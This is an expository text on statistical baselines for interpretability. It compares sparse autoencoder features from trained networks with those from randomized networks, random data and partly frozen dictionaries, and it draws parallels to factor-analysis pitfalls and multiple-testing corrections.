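Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the most non-Gaussian directions. Like varimax, it can't find the original axes of independent Gaussian variables of equal variance. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains that it can recover non-Gaussian variables up to sign, scale and order. Sparse variables are strongly non-Gaussian. For example, a variable that is zero 99% of the time and otherwise normally distributed has an excess kurtosis of 297. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses this type of variable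 as an example where ICA and dictionary learning are nearly interchangeable.

Some evidence also suggests that networks learn non-Gaussian directions. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) reports that ICA on patches of natural images yields filters similar to those in the first layer of image-recognition networks. In three such networks, the projections onto the first-layer filters became much less Gaussian between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps.

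Superposition weakens the signal because other features interfere. Suppose that 73,728 equally strong features point in random directions in 2,304 dimensions, and that 160 of them are active on the average token. Each feature then contributes only about 3% of the variance along its own direction. The excess kurtosis there would be about 0.44, compared with 0.02 along a random direction. With a million tokens, this difference would be easy to detect, but 0.02 is also almost four times the sampling error, so a test would probably reject the Gaussian reference even for a random direction. A latent's score therefore needs to exceed the scores of random directions, not just zero.

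*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared SAE decoder directions, ICA directions and random directions in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activations per layer. Activations were substantially more non-Gaussian along SAE directions than along random ones, and most non-Gaussian along ICA directions. The ICA result is less surprising because ICA selects directions for non-Gaussianity. A fair reference for it would be the directions that ICA finds in Gaussian data. The SAE result is more informative because the SAE training loss does not include kurtosis, although sparsity is a form of non-Gaussianity. Like principal component analysis, ICA also can't return more components than there are coordinates.

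Differences in length between activations can raise kurtosis without any features. If half the tokens come from a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half from one with a standard deviation of 3, the excess kurtosis is 1.92 in every direction. The extremely long activations at the first token would have a much larger effect. Liu and Han reduce this problem by dividing every activation by its length before they fit ICA. One can also rescale the vectors in the random reference so that their lengths vary as much as those of the real activations.

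### An early test of the sparsity assumption

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested whether activations are sparse combinations of features at all. Earlier work had mostly judged sparse coding by whether people could interpret the results. Their main measure was the normalized loss,

(‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁) / (λ z_max)

where the numerator is the standard SAE loss averaged over activations and z_max is the average of the largest latent value for each activation. It roughly counts the active latents, with less weight for weak ones and a penalty for imperfect reconstruction. If the reconstruction is perfect and four latents are active with a value of 2, the normalized loss is 8/2 = 4. If two of them have a value of 1 instead, it is 6/2 = 3.

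On artificial data with 1,024 random features in 256 dimensions, the measure stayed close to the correct number of active features up to about 20. It also separated sparse data from three kinds of non-sparse data: a round Gaussian, a round cloud with very heavy tails, and coordinates that were each randomly 1 or −1. Simpler measures did worse. The number of nonzero latents did not reliably distinguish the heavy-tailed cloud from sparse data, and the unnormalized loss did not reliably distinguish the Gaussian from sparse data.

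The token embeddings of BERT, TinyStories, GPT-Neo and GPT-2 models all had a much lower normalized loss than the round Gaussian. In four BERT models, activations were sparse in every layer and sparsest in the first and last. Some directions were also easy to interpret. For example, the GPT-2 embedding of "season" split into directions for television shows, seasons of the year and lengths of time.

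The Gaussian reference was too easy to beat because it had the same variance in every direction, unlike real embeddings. If nearly all the variance lies in ten dimensions, about ten latents are enough to reconstruct even Gaussian data. Some of the apparent sparsity could therefore come from the covariance, and a comparison with a Gaussian that had the same covariance as the embeddings would have shown how much.

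Conversely, a result close to the Gaussian reference would not prove that there are no sparse features. Deng and colleagues warn that their measures may work less well when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because a sum of many sparse features starts to look Gaussian. The measures still worked with eight features per coordinate, but the Gemma-2-2B SAE has 32 latents per coordinate.

Later evidence suggests that activations are only partly sparse. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction improved smoothly as they allowed more active latents, with no bend in the curve to indicate a natural choice for the number of features. They took this as some evidence against a single correct sparse decomposition. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* describes a related 2024 finding by Gao and colleagues that as SAEs get larger, their reconstruction error falls towards a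 constant above zero. Gao and colleagues speculated that the remaining error comes from denser components, such as Gaussian noise.

If activations contain both sparse features and a Gaussian part, the full table of activations will differ from a covariance-matched Gaussian, but some latents may still fit only the Gaussian part. Rejecting the null model for the whole table does not show that every latent captures a sparse feature, so the researcher has to test latents individually.

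### Randomized networks and dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability methods produce similar results on networks with random weights. For example, SAEs can return apparently interpretable features from untrained transformers.

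The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on the trained network and on randomized copies of it, then calculate a p-value from how many copies score at least as well as the trained network. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is already below 0.05.

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property of the text from activations. In one experiment, linear probes used BERT's average activation to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. The experiment used 1,000 sentences, with 100 randomized copies of BERT as the null model. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized networks.

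BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. In a randomized network, each word still has its own random vector, so the average activation retains information about which words occur. A probe can therefore learn that "terrible" suggests a negative review without relying on anything the network learned. The trained network's advantage also grew in later layers, although it did not reach significance.

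In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. This time the randomized networks kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and the last of them scored about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline. Training the later layers had therefore added some geographical information, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings. If the probe had been compared only with guessing, all of that information could have been mistaken for the work of the later layers.

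A randomized network can't solve every problem. The paper distinguishes estimation error from non-identifiability. Estimation error is variation due to limited data, random starting points or uncorrected multiple tests, and more data and better statistics reduce it. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so more data of the same kind will not help.

The paper illustrates this with a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, so three explanations fit all the normal inputs and outputs: the output depends only on A, only on B, or on both. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that it depends only on B. Doing the same to B rules out the explanation that it depends only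 on A.

SAEs have a similar problem when different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well. All of them could beat every randomized network. The paper recommends adding interventions or restricting the admissible explanations, for example by requiring sparsity. If several explanations still fit, researchers should report all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

### Testing 73,728 latents at once

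The original salmon result came from testing many brain locations without correcting for the number of tests. The same mistake is easy to make with a large dictionary. At a threshold of 0.05, about 3,700 of 73,728 latents would pass by chance.

The Bonferroni correction would prevent this, but it needs about 1.5 million random draws per latent. That may be feasible for shuffled labels, because each draw only reorders a list and leaves the latents unchanged. Training a new SAE for every draw, at 12 hours each, would take about 2,000 years. A more basic problem is that a particular latent in one SAE has no counterpart in an SAE trained on random data, so the researcher can't build a separate null distribution for it by retraining.

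Pooling solves both problems by comparing each real latent with all the latents from all the random SAEs. Training twenty random SAEs takes ten days and gives 20 × 73,728 = 1,474,560 null values, just enough for the Bonferroni threshold. But pooling assumes that all latents have the same null distribution, which is often false because a statistic such as kurtosis is noisier for latents that are rarely active. The researcher can restrict each comparison to random latents that are active about as often, but then needs more random SAEs to get the same resolution in each group. The null values are also not fully independent, because one unusual training run can affect thousands of latents.

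With the maximum-statistic method, the researcher records only the highest score in each random SAE. A real latent passes if its score is above the 95th percentile of these maxima. This limits the probability of accepting even one false latent to 5%, however strongly the latents depend on one another. Parallel analysis also uses a maximum when it compares the first eigenvalue with the 95th percentile, because the largest eigenvalue is the maximum variance over all directions. Nineteen random SAEs are enough for the 5% limit if the real latent scores higher than every maximum. But a single latent with an unusually high score in a random SAE can set a threshold that most real features do not reach.

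False discovery rate control limits the average share of false latents among those that pass a threshold, accepting some errors to find more features. Suppose 5,000 latents in the real SAE score above the threshold, compared with 500 in a random SAE of the same size. About 500 of the 5,000 would then be false, a rate of 10%. The researcher can move the threshold until the estimated rate is acceptable.

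| Method | What it limits | Random draws needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni with separate nulls | Chance of any false latent | About 1.5 million per latent | Requires a null distribution for each latent |
| Bonferroni with a pooled null | Chance of any false latent | 20 SAEs | Latents may have different null distributions |
| Maximum statistic | Chance of any false latent | 19 SAEs | Misses weaker features |
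| False discovery rate with a pooled null | Average share of false latents | A few SAEs | Does not show which latents are false |

With so few SAEs, the pooled Bonferroni test and the maximum-statistic test are nearly the same, since both require a real latent to score higher than every latent in every random SAE. For a large dictionary, false discovery rate control is probably the most useful choice, because a researcher cataloguing features can tolerate some errors. A safety claim based on a single latent needs a stricter test.

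The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses a separate p-value for each latent to control the false discovery rate. If m is the number of latents and q the acceptable false discovery rate, it finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kq/m, then accepts the k latents with the smallest p-values. With 99 draws per latent, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. At a false discovery rate of 10%, latents with this p-value pass only if they make up at least a tenth of all latents, or 7,373. About 737 would reach it by chance. The procedure therefore needs far fewer draws than Bonferroni when thousands of latents stand out, but with 99 draws it accepts none when only a hundred do.

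*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controlled the false discovery rate with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents as the original. The researcher generates it without the labels, so it contains no extra information about them. Enkhbayar trained a logistic regression to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the latents and their knockoffs. Each latent's score, W, is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

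If a latent adds no information about sentiment, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The researcher accepts latents with scores of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M had 32,768 latents, too many to estimate their covariance from 4,096 sentences, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active. Of these, 129 passed the threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 scored −0.158 or lower.

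The knockoffs came from a covariance-matched Gaussian, fitted to the latents instead of the activations. A Gaussian fits sparse latents poorly because they are often exactly zero and Gaussian values almost never are. The 10% limit is exact only if the knockoffs follow the true distribution of the latents, so here it is approximate. Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75% of latents that failed represent noise or spurious correlations, but their failure doesn't show that. A latent for dates could be a real feature that is unrelated to sentiment, and a latent for praise could fail because another latent already carries the same information.

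## Can random data or an untrained network yield features that look meaningful?

People can find convincing names for factors computed from random numbers and for latents from untrained networks, so a convincing name is weak evidence that a factor or latent is real. Psychologists name a factor by looking for what the tests with large loadings have in common. Interpretability researchers describe a latent in much the same way, from the text on which it is most active. Both fields have often treated convincing names as such evidence.

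### Naming factors in random numbers

*On the interpretation of factor analysis* (Armstrong and Soelberg, 1968) presented what looked like an ordinary study in which fifty employees rated their supervisors on 20 traits, such as "kind", "humble" and "ambitious". Following common practice, Armstrong and Soelberg ran a principal component analysis on the correlations, kept every component with an eigenvalue above one, and rotated the result. This gave nine factors accounting for 71% of the variance.

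The factors were easy to name. "Warm", "active", "enthusiastic" and "ambitious" had loadings between 0.55 and 0.72 on one factor, which was named "social leadership". Another factor, with loadings of −0.72 for both "sensitive" and "democratic" and 0.69 for "responsible", was named "fascism". Earlier studies that seemed to support the solution were also easy to recall.

The employees were invented, and their ratings were random numbers from a published table. Armstrong and Soelberg had attached the trait names before the analysis. They ran the analysis only once, so they did not select numbers that gave unusually good results.

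The Marchenko–Pastur law closely predicts their result. For 20 unrelated variables and 50 people, it predicts that about 43% of the eigenvalues are above one, which gives between eight and nine factors that together account for about 70% of the variance. Noise in a table of this size is therefore enough to produce the 71%, even though that figure makes the factors sound like a good summary of the data.

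Rotation made the factors easier to interpret, because it can give each factor a few large loadings even when the data are noise. Three of the nine factors had only one trait with a loading above 0.5, so their names ("sincerity", "kindness" and "tactfulness") repeated that trait. Such a name fits perfectly but is not evidence that several traits share a cause.

Armstrong and Soelberg then examined 46 factor analyses published in six journals between 1962 and 1966. Thirty reported no measure of reliability, 27 reported no measure of validity, and 21 reported neither. Several had results that seemed no more impressive than those from random data.

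They suggested three remedies. A researcher can split the sample and compare the loadings from the two halves, write down the expected factors in advance, or run the same analysis on random data with the same size and distribution. For the random data, they proposed comparing the number of factors, the variance explained, and the average size of the largest loadings. This goes further than parallel analysis, which tests only eigenvalues, because it also checks the loadings that researchers use to name the factors.

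### Rotating noise to fit a theory

Writing down the expected factors in advance offers less protection than it seems to. John Horn in 1967, and Lloyd Humphreys and colleagues in 1969, rotated factors from random data to fit a theory they had chosen beforehand. Armstrong and Soelberg cite Horn's paper for the underlying problem that the researcher must make many subjective choices during the analysis.

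Rotation gives researchers freedom to fit factors to a theory. Suppose a theory predicts which of 20 tests should load on a factor. The prediction is a list of 20 numbers, for example ones for five tests and zeros for the rest. A researcher who has kept nine factors has nine lists of 20 loadings, and rotation lets them combine these lists to match the prediction as closely as possible.

In random data, the nine lists span an arbitrary nine-dimensional part of a 20-dimensional space. On average, their best combination captures 9/20 of the squared length of any prediction, so its cosine similarity with the prediction is about √0.45, or 0.67, compared with a typical 0.22 for a single random list. This assumes that the researcher fits each factor separately and lets the factors correlate, since uncorrelated factors allow less freedom. The fit improves as the number of factors approaches the number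 of tests, so the Kaiser criterion makes the problem worse by keeping too many factors.

A similarity of 0.67 would not be good evidence for the theory, even though it looks reasonable, because any other theory would have matched the data equally well. The fair comparison is with random data that the researcher has rotated towards the same prediction.

### Sparse autoencoders on randomized transformers

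Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with SAEs, testing whether an SAE still finds readable latents when the network has random weights. The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The ICLR 2026 version is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

They used five models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

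- the trained network
- a network in which Gaussian random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix
- a network randomized in the same way except for its embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the network, and its unembeddings, which turn the final activations into predictions
- the network at step 0, before any training
- a control, which is the trained network with a new random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurs.

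In the control, the word "the" gets a different starting vector each time it appears, so the activations contain no information about which words are in the text. Any readable latents would have to come from the scoring method.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 active latents per token and 64 latents for every coordinate. The largest model has 4,096 coordinates, so its SAEs have 262,144 latents each. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of web text, and they trained SAEs for every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest.

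To measure interpretability, they drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each latent from passages in which the latent was highly active. In a test called fuzzing, the same model then received the description and new passages with some tokens marked. The latent was active on the marked tokens in only some of these passages, and the model had to identify which ones.

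The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect description gives 1.

### Similar scores with and without training

At all five model sizes, the untrained networks scored much closer to the trained network than to the control. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because latents become more specific as the SAE grows.

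The effect of depth was less consistent. Scores fell in the deeper layers of the three smallest models, for trained and untrained networks alike. Scores did not decline overall in the 1-billion-parameter model, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the trained network's scores fell noticeably in the later layers. A second test, in which the language model judges whole passages instead of marked tokens, also gave similar scores for trained and randomized networks.

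Reconstruction measures showed broadly the same pattern. Explained variance was often far lower for the control than for the other versions, and the control's reconstruction error tended to rise with depth while the others' fell. The networks with newly drawn weights resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 network did. Heap and colleagues think this is because training changes the size of the weights, and the newly drawn weights match the trained sizes. A network at initialization may therefore not be the closest random reference for a trained one.

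Researchers often evaluate an SAE by replacing the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checking how well the network still predicts the next token. This measure can't be used to compare trained and random networks. A random network predicts very badly with either the original activations or the reconstruction, so the result doesn't show how good the reconstruction is.

The similarity did not depend much on how Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs. Results were qualitatively similar when they trained on a billion tokens and when they varied the number of latents per coordinate from 16 to 128. They also trained a very small SAE on the 1-billion-parameter model, with two latents per coordinate and four active at a time. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its interpretability scores were similar to the others. The average score therefore failed to distinguish a poor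 SAE from a good one, just as it had failed to distinguish random networks from trained ones.

This kind of baseline is practical to run. The final experiments took about 435 hours on a single processor, 350 of them on the largest model. For Pythia-160M, each version took about an hour, so 20 randomized copies, enough for a p-value below 0.05, would take less than a day.

### How many tokens a latent responds to

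Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents differed in kind even though their scores did not. Many SAE latents are active on only one token, such as "vegetables", and these are easy to describe. To measure this, they took the passages used to describe a latent and calculated the share pₜ of its total activity that falls on each distinct token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

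If all the activity is on "vegetables", the entropy is zero. If it is spread equally over four tokens, the entropy is log 4, and it continues to rise as the latent responds to more tokens. (The published values all lie below one, so they are probably on a rescaled version of this measure.)

Entropy increased with depth in the trained networks. In the randomized networks it was generally low and did not increase with depth, while in the control it was high throughout. We would expect this if training builds concepts that apply to many words, while random weights only pass on the identity of the current token.

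Heap and colleagues published details of two randomly sampled latents per layer from most versions of the largest model. The table gives averages for the earlier and later layers. Each average covers only eight latents, so the average scores have standard errors of up to about 0.05.

| Network | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
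| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Randomized except embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Randomized including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

High entropy alone is not a sign of an abstract concept. In the later layers, entropy is the same for the trained network as for the control, whose latents respond to many tokens because they are not selective. High entropy together with a high score is more informative. Of the 32 latents from the two randomized networks, only two had an entropy above 0.3, and they scored 0.62 and 0.66. Nine of the 16 latents from the trained network had an entropy above 0.3, and four of these scored above 0.8.

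The full samples of latents show the same pattern. In randomized networks, latents that responded to more tokens generally had lower scores. This relationship was weaker in the trained network, where some latents had both high entropy and an accurate description. One latent in layer 16, for example, responded to numbers used as identifiers in addresses and other formal text. It had an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96.

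Some descriptions from the randomized networks resemble the factor names of 1968. For example, one latent in layer 12 responded to several unrelated words. The language model described it as a set of nouns including "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog", and added that they seem to represent central aspects, written works, food and atmospheric conditions. This description scored 0.92, although it only lists words and explains them.

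A description can even score well when it looks wrong. Another latent, in layer 16, was active on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "parcourez". Its description, "Polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.95. Perhaps some of the passages used to write the description contained "beaucoup", as in "merci beaucoup". If the scoring model was given several passages together, it might also have relied on the same letters being marked repeatedly, rather than on the description.

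The score can also understate what a latent has learned. One latent in layer 20 of the trained network had the description "Initial or partial segments of personal names", but its published examples are mostly about actresses, including Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman.

### Why random weights preserve structure

Single-token latents are easy to explain because every token still has a fixed starting vector in a randomized network, which the residual stream carries forward. Token identity is also very sparse, since only one token occurs at each position.

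Heap and colleagues used toy models to explore two possible explanations. Random networks might preserve sparse structure already in their input, or they might create new sparse structure.

The argument for preservation is simplest for a single weight matrix. Suppose that the input is x = Dz + ε, where z lists the values of many sparse features, the columns of D are their directions, and ε is a little Gaussian noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

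Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The feature values z are unchanged, so they are just as sparse. Only the feature directions are different, and an SAE has to learn those anyway.

Because real networks also contain nonlinear steps, Heap and colleagues passed three sparse features in two dimensions through a small random network with a ReLU layer. In a scatter plot, the inputs formed arms along the feature directions. The outputs also formed arms, but with fewer points between them, which suggests that the random network made the sparse structure clearer.

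They followed this with a larger test. The inputs were 256-dimensional sums of about five active features out of 512. With a suitable sparsity penalty, SAEs recovered the feature directions almost perfectly from these inputs. For Gaussian inputs with the same mean and standard deviation, the SAEs' codes had to be much less sparse to reach the same explained variance. But after both kinds of input passed through a random network, the difference nearly disappeared. The outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs were Gaussian.

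ReLU makes this plausible. A ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input outputs zero half the time, and its output has an excess kurtosis of about 2.4. The next layer mixes many such units, which makes its outputs closer to Gaussian but may not make them fully Gaussian.

Heap and colleagues got a less clear result with GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from how often words occur near each other. The GloVe vectors allowed sparser codes than Gaussian data, but the difference was smaller than for the artificial features. Both the GloVe vectors and the Gaussian data became easier to code sparsely after passing through a random network. The Gaussian data matched only the mean and variance of the data it was compared with, so part of the difference could come from covariance.

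Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers, but only preservation can account for the readable latents. Sparsity that a network creates from noise has no connection to the text, so nobody could describe it by saying which words activate it. It could still help explain why SAEs reconstruct the activations of random networks so well. Feeding fresh noise into a randomized network would test this. The control instead feeds noise into a trained network, so it can't show what random weights alone do to noise.

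### What the result counts against

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these experiments. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the first version, contains two of the main responses. Some participants blamed the scoring method. Single-token latents are the easiest to describe, and one participant noted that every randomized-network example they had checked in the appendix was a latent of this type. The same participant pointed to a latent for position in the text, which they would not expect to find in a random network. Another participant was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

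If the score is at fault, researchers can't conclude from a high average score that the SAE has found the network's own concepts, even if most latents are easy to describe. The SAE may still contain such concepts, and a better score could identify them.

If SAEs mainly find structure in the text, a latent for "vegetables" in a random network is not an error, because the activations do contain this information and the description is accurate. But the result undermines the inference that a network with an accurate latent has learned to compute something. Improving the description or the score would not help, because both may already be perfect.

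These responses are compatible, and the evidence supports both. The scoring method failed when it gave the wrong description a score of 0.95. The many correct descriptions of single-token latents are a more serious problem, because a better scoring method would also score them highly.

Neither response shows that trained networks ignore such latents. A language model needs information about the current word to predict the next one, so a trained network may well use a direction for "vegetables". Finding the same direction in a random network shows only that its presence in the trained network is not evidence of learning.

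The early version of the paper said the result suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into the computations a model has learned. The later version explicitly does not claim that SAEs find only what is in a random network, and it limits its conclusion to average scores. This narrower conclusion is better supported, since the entropy results differ between trained and random networks. Korznikov and colleagues instead keep the trained network and randomize parts of the SAE.

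### An earlier comparison in a one-layer transformer

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had already compared trained and random weights in a much smaller model. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. For the random version, they shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their distribution.

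The shuffled network also produced many latents that each responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The other latents were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible interpretations for most of them. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

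However, their median automated score was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one. This score measured how well a language model could use the description of a latent to predict how active it would be on new text. The shuffled network scored higher again because of single-token latents, which were more common there and responded more consistently to their token, even when only weakly active. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher, while those from the shuffled network scored about as low as ordinary neurons with several unrelated meanings.

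Even the single-token latents may differ between the two networks. In the trained network, a small SAE had latents that responded to the token "P" in every context. Larger SAEs split these into latents for "P" in different contexts, each affecting the predictions differently. A latent that looks like a plain token detector can therefore combine several more specific ones.

Human raters scored latents from the trained network higher, but the comparison was not entirely fair. Up to three of the 14 possible points depended on whether a latent's effect on the next-token predictions matched its interpretation. Random weights can produce a sensible effect only by luck, so latents from the shuffled network were almost certain to lose these points.

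This disadvantage also suggests a better test, which is to check whether a latent has a sensible effect on the model's output. An SAE learns only from activations, not from what later parts of the network do with them. Bricken and colleagues argue that correlations in the text could produce a readable latent but could not by themselves give it a sensible effect on the output. If a latent responds to Arabic text and also makes Arabic tokens more likely, its effect on those tokens must come from the model.

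In one test of how latents affect a network's output, a language model received a latent's description and predicted which tokens the latent would make more likely. Half of the candidate tokens were ones the latent did promote and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained network's latents, 53% for its neurons and 50% for latents from the shuffled network. Unlike the automated score for activity, this measure ranks the networks in the expected order.

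They also removed latents, or fixed them at high values, and observed how the model's predictions changed. When they fixed a latent at a high value, the model generated text that matched the latent's interpretation. Such effects are unusually easy to interpret in a one-layer model because the latents act almost directly on the output. In a deep network, later layers can transform the effect of an early-layer latent many times before it reaches the output.

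### Board games

The clearest difference between trained and random networks comes from board games. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers, each with eight layers and 512 coordinates. One had learned from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Both models saw only lists of moves, not the board.

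This let Karvonen and colleagues use known facts instead of written descriptions. For every position, they could calculate whether a given piece was on a given square, which gives 768 properties in chess and 128 in Othello. They trained SAEs on the activations after the sixth layer and measured in two ways how well the latents matched these properties.

The first measure, coverage, takes the F1 score of the latent that best detects each property and averages these scores over all the properties. The F1 score combines how often a latent is right when it is active with how many of the true cases it finds. Board reconstruction takes the latents that were right at least 95% of the time on 1,000 games, uses them to predict the pieces on the board in another 1,000 games, and calculates the F1 score of those predictions.

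The table gives the best result for each method. For comparison, it includes linear probes, which were trained directly on the board positions.

| Measure | SAE on a random network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

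The random networks' coverage is above zero partly because some properties are common. If a property holds in 20% of positions, a latent that is always active has an F1 score of 0.33 for that property. Reconstruction excludes such latents because it only uses those that are right 95% of the time, so the random networks score close to zero on that metric.

The trained networks stand out here because the current move rarely determines the rest of the board. In Othello, a disc can change colour several times after a player places it, so the network has to combine many earlier moves to compute its present colour. Single-token latents, which are enough for a high interpretability score in language, help little with this.

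Language has no comparable list of facts that a network must infer from context. Karvonen and colleagues also note that their measures depend on which properties the researcher includes. A latent for a strategic idea missing from the list would not raise the scores, even if it were real. Comparing SAEs with probes on the same properties is still informative. In chess, the probes reached 0.98 on a trained network whose best SAE had a coverage of only 0.48, so the activations contained almost complete information about the board that individual latents did not isolate.

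## Do trained dictionaries do better than partly random ones?

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random ones, all using activations from trained networks. If the usual evaluation scores reflect learned features, a fully trained SAE should score clearly higher than one that could not learn its directions.

### Three frozen baselines

Each baseline restricts either the encoder vectors, which determine when the latents are active, or the decoder directions:

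- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has moved too far.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder vectors keep their random values, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

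These SAEs are therefore only partly random. With a frozen decoder, for instance, training can still choose freely when each latent is active.

Korznikov and colleagues trained the SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The Llama SAEs have 131,072 latents each. They trained every SAE on 500 million tokens, in the same order and with the same settings. The main comparisons use BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160 and three training runs per variant.

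### Four scores

Explained variance, the simplest score, measures only reconstruction. The other three measure how useful or understandable the latents are.

To measure auto-interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 latents from each SAE. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most. A separate copy of the model then used the description to judge whether the latent was active on each of 100 passages, half of which activated it. The score is the share of correct judgements, so guessing gives 0.5. A trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and its soft-frozen version 0.88, with one training run each. Some of the best latents in the baselines had fairly abstract descriptions, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

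Sparse probing tests whether single latents correspond to known concepts, such as a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news story. For each concept, the researcher picks the latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept. A simple classifier then predicts the concept from that latent alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy. Another version uses the five latents with the largest differences.

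The causal editing test uses RAVEL, a benchmark that checks whether changing some latents changes one fact and leaves others alone. For example, a researcher copies the values of selected latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the target fact changes as intended and how often the other facts stay the same.

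The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with standard deviations over the three runs. "Covariance" marks random directions that follow the covariance of real activations.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 ± 0.000 | 0.669 ± 0.010 | 0.768 ± 0.013 | 0.562 ± 0.027 |
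| Frozen decoder, covariance | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance | 0.112 ± 0.004 | 0.609 ± 0.010 | 0.682 ± 0.008 | 0.400 ± 0.039 |

Matching the covariance of the activations helps a frozen decoder reconstruct them but makes a frozen encoder much worse. The encoder may do worse because many of its vectors then point in similar high-variance directions, so their latents are active on the same tokens.

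### How close is the match?

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. In their abstract, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing, and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72, and 0.72 for trained SAEs. However, each baseline figure is the highest score that any baseline reached. The 0.69 for probing comes from the covariance version of the frozen decoder, which reaches only 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which reaches only 0.66 on probing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure, and picking the highest of five noisy scores tends to overstate how well the baselines do.

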